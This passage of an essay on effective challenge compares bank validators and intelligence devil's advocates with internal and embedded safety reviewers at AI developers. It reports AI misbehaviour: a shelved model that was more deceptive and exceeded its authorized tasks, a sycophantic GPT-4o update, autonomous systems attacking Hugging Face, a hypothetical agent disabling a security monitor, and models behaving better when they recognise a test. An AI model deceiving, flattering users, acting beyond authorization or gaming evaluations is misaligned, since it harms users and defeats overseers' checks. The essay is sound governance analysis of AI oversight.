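Marchio calls the unit a success but names no decision that it changed. The unit also existed throughout the period when American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2005 a presidential commission on that failure still saw a need for formal contrarian analysis by groups "licensed to be troublesome". Readers can easily find a paper interesting and then set it aside if it aims only to provoke thought, so this mandate may protect the writers but reduce their influence. Analysts on a temporary tour can also expect to return to offices whose work they have criticized, like auditors at companies that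 use internal audit as a route into management.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the US State Department set up a Dissent Channel instead of appointing dissenters. The channel let employees who already disagreed with a policy write to the department's leaders without their supervisors' approval.

Under the rules in force in the early 2020s, employees' messages went to the Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the secretary of state. That office passed them to senior leaders and normally had to reply substantively within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbade reprisals. Employees could write only about policy, not personal grievances, and in most years they sent a handful of messages.

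An early case shows the kind of reprisal the ban was meant to prevent. In April 1971, American officials in Dacca, then in East Pakistan, sent a telegram condemning their government's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. Archer Blood, the consul general, endorsed it. The Nixon administration kept its policy and removed Blood from his post.

Later messages attracted many signatures but seldom clearly changed a policy. In 2016, 51 officials called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. In January 2017, about 1,000 officials signed a protest against President Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary suggested they accept the program or leave.

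In July 2021, staff at the embassy in Kabul sent a message warning that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urging a faster evacuation. The effect of this message is harder to judge. The administration announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States a day later, too soon for the message to have been the main cause. Kabul fell in August.

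The Kabul message mostly concerned facts that people at the embassy were especially well placed to know. The travel ban protest was largely about values, and an elected government may understand such a protest and still reject it. Therefore, even if the messages rarely change policy, that doesn't prove that nobody read them.

### Access without the power to stop anything

Each of these institutions gave dissenters some protection and a way to reach senior people. The institutions met the three conditions for effective challenge to different degrees.

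| | Competence | Incentives | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli unit | Strong by Kuperwasser's account, though few staff by 2023 | Strong, since criticism is the job | Direct access, but dependent on the director's trust |
| Red Cell | Skilled analysts covering a very wide range of subjects | Strong during a tour, possibly weaker near its end | Access to senior officials, with no duty on them to respond |
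| Dissent Channel | Often strong, because writers know the country or policy | Weak, with little to gain and a career at risk | Access and a right to a reply |

The Israeli unit comes closest to meeting all three, which makes its failure in 2023 more troubling. Its chief saw the danger, had reason to report it and reached the right people, but he had no power to make anyone act.

A bank's validator can have the authority to restrict a model's use. Where a bank's policy forbids the use of unvalidated models, the head of lending must get the validator's approval or openly obtain an exception, whereas a general can ignore a devil's advocate without any such formal step.

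A validator can have a veto, or at least the power to delay, because she is supposed to approve sound models. There is good reason not to give a devil's advocate the same power, since someone who must oppose every plan would stop the good ones too. A bank should therefore not turn its validators into devil's advocates, for example by setting them a target for rejections, because managers would then have better grounds for ignoring their objections and taking away their authority.

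Intelligence assessments are also harder to restrict than models. A bank can cap online lending at 5,000 loans while it looks for the cause of the extra defaults, but an army has no similar way to limit its reliance on an assessment that a neighbor is about to attack. It can still take precautions while the argument continues. Under the 1975 proposal, a serious objection would trigger those precautions only where a mistake would do great harm, which is a sensible rule.

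Banks could also borrow the Dissent Channel's right to a reply but change what happens while the reply is pending. Under the State Department's rules, the disputed policy stayed in force until someone answered, so delay suited its supporters. A bank could, for example, give the head of lending 30 working days to answer the finding on online incomes, and keep the online cut-off at 620 until the validator has tested the answer. The lending division would then lose business each week its head didn't reply, which would give the head a reason to answer quickly and with evidence.

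## Who reviews safety inside frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, also employ people to find faults in models that managers want to launch. These *internal safety reviewers* assess whether a model is safe to train further, use or release. A developer may use a new model for its own research long before customers see it, so a review just before release can come too late.

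### Who tests, reviews and decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company reviews a model's safety before release. Staff test the model for severe risks and report on its capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model and accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision.

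Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether to release a model. If they chose to go ahead, they had to send their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that can choose most of the directors.

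Anthropic has since added written risk reports, which some of its employees criticize. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one such report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work. The review mentions a draft critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team (METR, 2026). This team's work is probably the closest to a bank validator's of the groups described here.

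Google described a different arrangement in its technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025). Evaluators from outside the development team ran a separate set of safety tests and kept the test questions from the developers, much as the scorecard's validator held back 1,000 loans. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the results and made the release decisions. Because the council both reviews and decides, it can't be overruled the way a validator can, and any disagreement happens among its members.

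Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team decides whether to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

In the table, "undisclosed" means the developer did not specify the point in these documents. Developers revise their rules often, and most of these documents date from 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Staff and outside evaluators | Staff and outside evaluators | Developers, then separate evaluators | Staff and outside experts |
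| Who writes the risk assessment | Staff, unit undisclosed | Staff, unit undisclosed | Undisclosed | Staff, unit undisclosed |
| Who reviews it | Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, for some reports | Safety Advisory Group | Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviewers from several fields, as needed |
| Who decides on release | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Responsibility and Safety Council | A leadership team |
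| To whom the reviewers report | Undisclosed | Company leadership | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Whether the board hears of disagreement | It receives internal feedback with the decision | It can ask for reports, but no duty to pass on dissent is stated | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### From testing the finished model to working inside

Until recently, outside reviewers mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. But METR said it had relatively little time to test o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

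These testers also needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, according to contract terms printed in the company's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered to pay all assessors, though some declined, and said payment never depended on the results.

The case for earlier access grew stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of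 a model. An outsider who sees only the model can't check those controls. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to do embedded evaluations itself, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

METR had already tried a broader review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw *chains of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

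In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of *embedded assessors* "ongoing, employee-like access". Embedded assessors belong to an outside organization but work inside the developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise.

### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. It encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the developer they assess.

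METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's permission. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can require redactions in categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But Anthropic decides what falls into the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

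METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published three weeks after the announcement, shows how much redaction can matter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work as equal to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with about fifteen staff interviews and no payment from Anthropic. That is about 27 weeks of one person's time, or a little more than three scorecard validations at eight weeks each.

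METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

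For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only the categories it announced in October. The case is therefore not a fair test of the new terms. It does show the value of letting a reviewer disclose redactions, because readers would not otherwise have known how much was missing.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and declined to hand over the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess. The committee therefore has to rely on METR's judgment of evidence it can't see.

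Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that supervisors place in the largest banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR acknowledges), and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The last point is the strongest, because a bank can't revoke its examiners' authority. Anthropic may partly agree, since it planned to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

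### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

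METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions, and it sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

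The fourth assessor, the nonprofit Transluce, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior over six weeks from early December. The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are unusually detailed:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Payment | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve each person, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
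| Access | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. OpenAI decides on further requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |
| Redactions | OpenAI sees the report early and can request them for non-public information. Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions |
| Internal-only models | Transluce may not publish its results |
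| Board | The Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted findings and can hear disputes |

Outsiders can test internal-only models only by embedding, so the ban on publishing results about those models removes part of the reason to embed. The board committee will at least see the results, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to that committee if OpenAI's executives do not settle it.

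Apollo's terms on redactions are similar. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. OpenAI can also gain time. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the principles it published for assessors in September include a period for fixing problems before publication. Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about a model that is about to be released.

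The rules on conversations with employees may be the most restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An internal reviewer whose warning management has ignored may therefore not be able to tell an assessor about it in confidence.

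Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but concluded that it does not fulfill Altman's promise.

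### What the accord and the laws require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to set up their teams before they know what standards will apply.

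The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes into more detail about how a developer should organize itself. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assign separate responsibility for owning risks, for supporting and monitoring how the company manages them, and for assuring the board or another independent body that this works. This division closely resembles a bank's three lines of defense. Signatories should also give risk staff enough independence to assess risks without bias, let people challenge decisions, and not retaliate against those who report concerns to the authorities. They need outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that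 they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain how they use outside assessors. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law does not specify who should decide whether to release a model.

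SB 53 protects the people who assess these risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, such as a failure to follow the published framework. The protection covers reports to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. A reviewer therefore has a legal route to the board even if the developer's framework doesn't mention dissent, but only for such dangers and violations. The law would usually not cover a disagreement about whether a test was good enough, unless the developer had run a weaker test than it promised in its framework.

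New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It adds no separate protection for AI developers' staff, who have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### Releases stopped and concerns overruled

Internal tests can stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. Giving up a planned release is a sacrifice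 that is hard to fake, though OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is less clear whether the reviewers had to overcome any opposition.

OpenAI went ahead with an earlier release, the April 2025 update to its model GPT-4o, despite testers' doubts. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but automated tests and trials with users looked good. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised to give testers' impressions more weight. Managers had preferred numbers to a judgment the testers could not yet prove, though they had not silenced anyone. The head of lending might do the same when a validator has only a suspicion about incomes.

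Employees have also complained about lack of time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In another case, the reviewers apparently had no chance to object. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its search engine with GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. A bank that did the same would be using an unvalidated model without an approved exception.

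These cases became public because employees spoke to reporters or a company chose to explain itself, so they can't show how often either outcome occurs.

Outside reviewers have had a more visible effect on developers' methods and documents than on their decisions. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. Outside assessors recommended changes to this test, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it declined the rest.

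METR's review of another Anthropic risk report had a similar effect. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May 2026, when customers had been using the model for about three months, METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because evidence from after the model's release supported it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report.

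## What effective challenge would require of AI developers' internal reviewers

US supervisors wrote the three conditions for effective challenge (competence, incentives and influence) for banks, but an AI developer could adopt them as rules for its own reviewers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) considers firms that let AI agents act on their behalf. It concludes that all three conditions also apply to the people who test those agents, and that influence includes the authority to block deployment. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own.

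### Requirements that an auditor could check

A rule that reviewers must be competent and independent is hard to enforce. Narrower requirements are easier to enforce because they leave records that an auditor or board member can read.

| Condition | Requirement | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Reviewers are skilled enough to do the researchers' jobs | How many deliberately planted faults they find |
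| Competence | They get the version the company will release, and its training record | Access logs and a list of refused requests |
| Competence | They have time and computing power that research managers can't take back | Days between full access and the decision, and computing hours promised and received |
| Incentives | Nobody responsible for the launch sets their pay, rating or promotion | Who signed their appraisals |
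| Incentives | A release does not make them richer | Their shares and the terms of any grants |
| Influence | They can delay a release or internal use | Whether anyone used the model during a delay |
| Influence | Anyone who overrules them gives written reasons | The reasons, and their date |
| Influence | They can take a dispute to the board without permission | Board papers that contain the reviewers' own words |

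The training record matters because it shows what the company rewarded the model for and how its behavior changed during training. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) apply the auditing principle that auditors without a minimum level of access can give only "limited assurance" and should explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. A developer could add a rule that a report with limited assurance never counts as approval.

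Reviewers also need to start before training ends because they have little time between releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, while a rapid audit takes six to eight weeks. An audit that began only when training ended would take up 38% to 51% of that interval.

Paying reviewers in shares is the hardest problem. Gomez and colleagues want auditors insulated from incentives tied to developing or deploying models, but technology companies often pay staff partly in shares. Suppose a reviewer holds $1 million of shares in a company that is about to release a model. There is a 1 in 200 chance that the release causes a disaster that destroys the company and costs the public 100 times what the company is worth. Otherwise, the release raises the company's value by 4%. The reviewer would gain $34,800 on average from the release, while the expected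 loss to the public would be half the company's value. Making the reviewer keep the shares for ten years would not help, because their value can't fall below zero however bad the disaster is.

The company could pay reviewers in cash instead of shares, and replace any shares they already own with a fund invested in other companies. Good reviewers might then move to research, where they could still get rich from shares. A cash payment set once a year to match the average researcher's share grant would remove most of that temptation. Reviewers would still feel loyal to colleagues who are waiting to launch.

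Giving reviewers influence through a power to delay is easier to defend than giving them a permanent veto. A 14-day hold takes up 13% of a 110-day interval, which is a tolerable delay for a false alarm. The board could extend the hold if the dispute continues.

Developers' written rules are still far from complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and the highest was 49%. A framework that combined the best provisions already in use would have scored 75%, so a developer could improve its framework a great deal by adopting its competitors' provisions. These scores cover only the written frameworks, and a company's practice may be better or worse.

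### One release decision

Suppose a developer plans to release a programming agent on June 1. The agent works for hours on a customer's computers without supervision, so the main worry is that it will take actions nobody authorized, such as switching off a security monitor. The company's limit is one such action in 200 tasks (0.5%). Its testers saw two in 2,000 tasks (0.1%).

Under the requirements, the project would first stop in March, when staff want to use the agent for their own work, because internal use also needs a reviewer's approval. The reviewer allows the use on condition that the company keeps full logs.

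On May 4 the research team gives the reviewer an April version of the model and no training record. She refuses to start because the team is still training the model. She gets the final version and the record on May 11. If company policy guarantees four weeks from full access, the earliest possible decision is June 8, a week after the planned launch. The research team could have avoided this delay by handing everything over sooner, and it will probably do so next time.

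The reviewer learns from the record that the team trained the agent in the same simulated office network that the testers use. The agent may have learned how to behave only in that network, so she recreates 300 tasks from the internal logs and finds six unauthorized actions, or 2%. At the testers' rate of 0.1%, she would have expected 0.3, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. If customers run a million tasks in the first month, the company should expect about 20,000 unauthorized actions instead of 1,000.

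Suppose a reviewer raises a concern about an agent before launch, and the head of product replies that employees give the agent unusually difficult tasks. The reply may be true, and the reviewer still has to decide whether to hold the launch. If the head of product writes the reviewer's appraisal, or if the reviewer owns shares in the company, the reviewer has a reason to find the reply convincing. An auditor who finds either conflict of interest should have the company assign a different reviewer before the review starts.

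With neither problem, she imposes a 14-day hold on June 8. The company can use that time to test the head of product's explanation on another 300 tasks that resemble customers' work. If the rate stays near 2%, the chief executive can retrain the agent, release it but require a person to approve risky commands, or override the reviewer. A chief executive who overrides her has to state whether they dispute or accept the 2% rate, and the board receives both arguments before the launch. Requiring approval for risky commands is probably the best choice, much as a higher cut-off was for the online loans.

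That compromise would not be possible if the company planned to publish the model's weights, because it could neither impose the rule on people running their own copies nor withdraw the model later. Nagaraj and Lee make a more general point about irreversible harm. A bank holds capital to absorb losses from a bad model, but capital can't retrieve stolen data. In their mathematical model, only prevention works against such harm, though this assumes that a reviewer can't intercept the harmful action. Their argument favors giving reviewers the power to delay a release rather than relying on monitoring afterwards.

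### Where the reviewers should work

Supporters of separating model testing from development can point to a conflict of interest among the people who run the tests. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that researchers often evaluate the models they are developing. Because they want to release the models quickly, they may play down worrying results, consciously or not. A company's promise to pause if its safeguards are inadequate gives everyone involved another reason to find them adequate, because a pause would be very expensive.

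Schuett wants internal auditors who report directly to the board. They would sit in on discussions of test results, interview staff, check whether the company follows its safety framework, and receive warnings from employees who fear retaliation. The auditors' job would be to tell the board how far it can trust executives' reports about risk.

This proposal builds on Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), which assigns an AI company's staff to each line. Research leads and product managers form the first line, under an executive such as the chief scientist. Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line and challenge the first, and internal audit is the third. Large technology companies already have internal auditors, who would have to learn about AI, while smaller laboratories would have to set up an internal audit team.

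Schuett advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety teams, since they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. But those teams probably include most of the people who could have noticed the shared simulated network. Critics say the second line in banks often lacks the skill to challenge the business and may not realize that it sees only what the business chooses to show. Without safety researchers, a developer's second line could have the same weakness. A developer would do better to move some of them into the second line and train them for the job.

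Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces risk, although 75% of respondents to a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries said their organizations used it. He also cites studies of internal audit alone, including a survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany. In that study, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but their perceptions may not reflect an actual decline.

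He may be too pessimistic in suggesting that the evidence is missing partly because nobody can run randomized trials on how organizations are arranged, given the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. There are too few frontier developers for a trial that compares companies, but a single developer could randomly assign reviewers to different managers for hundreds of smaller decisions about internal use.

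The best argument for putting reviewers inside research teams is that they would learn about problems sooner. A reviewer who attended the team's meetings could have learned in March that the team was training the agent in the testers' network, and asked for a different set of tests. The separate reviewer learned this in May, when changing the tests meant a delay. Research teams also have the most expertise, and a separate reporting line cannot substitute for it.

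A reviewer who has spent three months with a team will find it hard to delay its launch. Bank examiners may later discover that friendly reviews missed serious faults, and can act on it. Staff at an AI developer face less such scrutiny, so reporting lines may matter more at AI companies than at banks. Like a bank, the developer could split the job between a reviewer who works with the team and one outside it, and give only the one outside the team the power to delay a launch.

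Outside reviewers with full access don't own the company's shares or expect a promotion there, and the public may believe them more readily. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal teams' work. Gomez and colleagues also favor a mix, in which a head of audit employed by the company brings in outside specialists and can withhold the most sensitive material from them. Outsourcing the whole function would expose more secrets and leave the auditors knowing less about how the company works.

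*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Participants warned against one organization selling services to a developer and later auditing it. The paper also lists random assignment of evaluators, the method the Gujarat researchers used, as a subject for research. Outside reviewers would still depend on the developer for access, and they can't delay a launch unless the company or a law gives them that power.

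### Where the comparison with banks is weakest

The scorecard's validator could count 120 defaults, but Jackson and colleagues observe that the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not happened, and that the models' purpose is to prevent them. A record without catastrophes is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low. If each release carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of 20 releases passing without one would be 98%. If each carried a 1% chance, it would still be 82%.

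Banks also rely on estimates they can hardly check, so the difference between them and AI developers is smaller than it looks. Nagaraj and Lee note that international rules set a bank's capital for credit losses at the 99.9th percentile, a level that losses should exceed in only one year in a thousand.

Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks. Reviewers can vary an uncertain assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. They can compare a risk model's assumptions with trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. They can also keep a list of assumptions and revisit it whenever a new model or kind of attack gives them reason to doubt one. In the release example, the first month of use would test the reviewer's forecast of 2%. A reviewer who forecasts common failures well has earned some trust, but may still be wrong about rare ones.

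A scorecard also gives the same answer in a test as in use, even though online applicants may adapt to it by overstating their incomes. Nagaraj and Lee warn that an AI system may recognize a test and behave better than it would in deployment, a problem they think has no equivalent in banking. They propose using realistic tests that the developers have never seen, as the reviewer did with the internal logs. Making tests realistic enough becomes harder as models get better at spotting small differences between a test and real work.

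According to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), banks' rules largely assume that a validated model stays stable between reviews. The experts in Jackson and colleagues' work preferred to update risk models whenever something important changes, not only on a fixed schedule. Developers could review AI models the same way, but the research team should not decide alone which changes are important enough to require a review.

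Bank validators also have the backing of supervisors, whereas an AI developer can usually revoke any power it gives its reviewers to delay releases. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes supervision modeled on the banking reforms after 2008. Developers would report dangerous capabilities to a government clearinghouse, and the required safeguards would tighten automatically as a company scaled up faster. One of the measures is the hours testers spend attacking a model, which companies could inflate with easy tests. Silicon Valley Bank failed even though it had supervisors, so supervision would not guarantee that anyone acted on a reviewer's warning in time.

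The shortage of experts affects every arrangement. According to Jackson and colleagues' experts, few people understand both AI and a specialist field such as biological weapons, and Schuett sees few candidates with experience in both AI and auditing. Many reviewers will therefore have worked for a developer or hope to work for one. Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Gomez and colleagues want a cooling-off period before people audit controls they helped to design. Long bans on changing jobs would leave too few reviewers, so short bans that cover only particular teams seem more practical, as they do for validators.

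Competition can defeat good internal rules, because a company that holds a launch may lose customers to one that doesn't. Schuett replies that delay can serve the company's own interest. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks internal audit might have added weeks or months. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Investors punished those public mistakes, but they may not punish a risk that stays hidden for years, so a common rule for all developers would protect reviewers better than each company's self-interest.

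Developers can use existing models to help review their successors. A forum post, *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, found no formal protocol at any AI company, or in any regulation, for when a model may take part in its own evaluation. Jackson and colleagues see a similar circularity in using AI models in place of human experts to estimate risks, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed.

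Human reviewers cannot realistically refuse all help from AI models, since no team can read millions of records of what an agent did. If an older model flags 40 suspicious records, people can read all 40 and confirm or dismiss them. But if it flags none, they cannot tell whether the agent behaved well or the model missed the problem. The reviewer could hide 50 known violations among the records and count how many the model finds, though the model may do worse on kinds of misbehavior that nobody thought to plant. A clean report from a model should therefore never replace the human reviewer's own tests.
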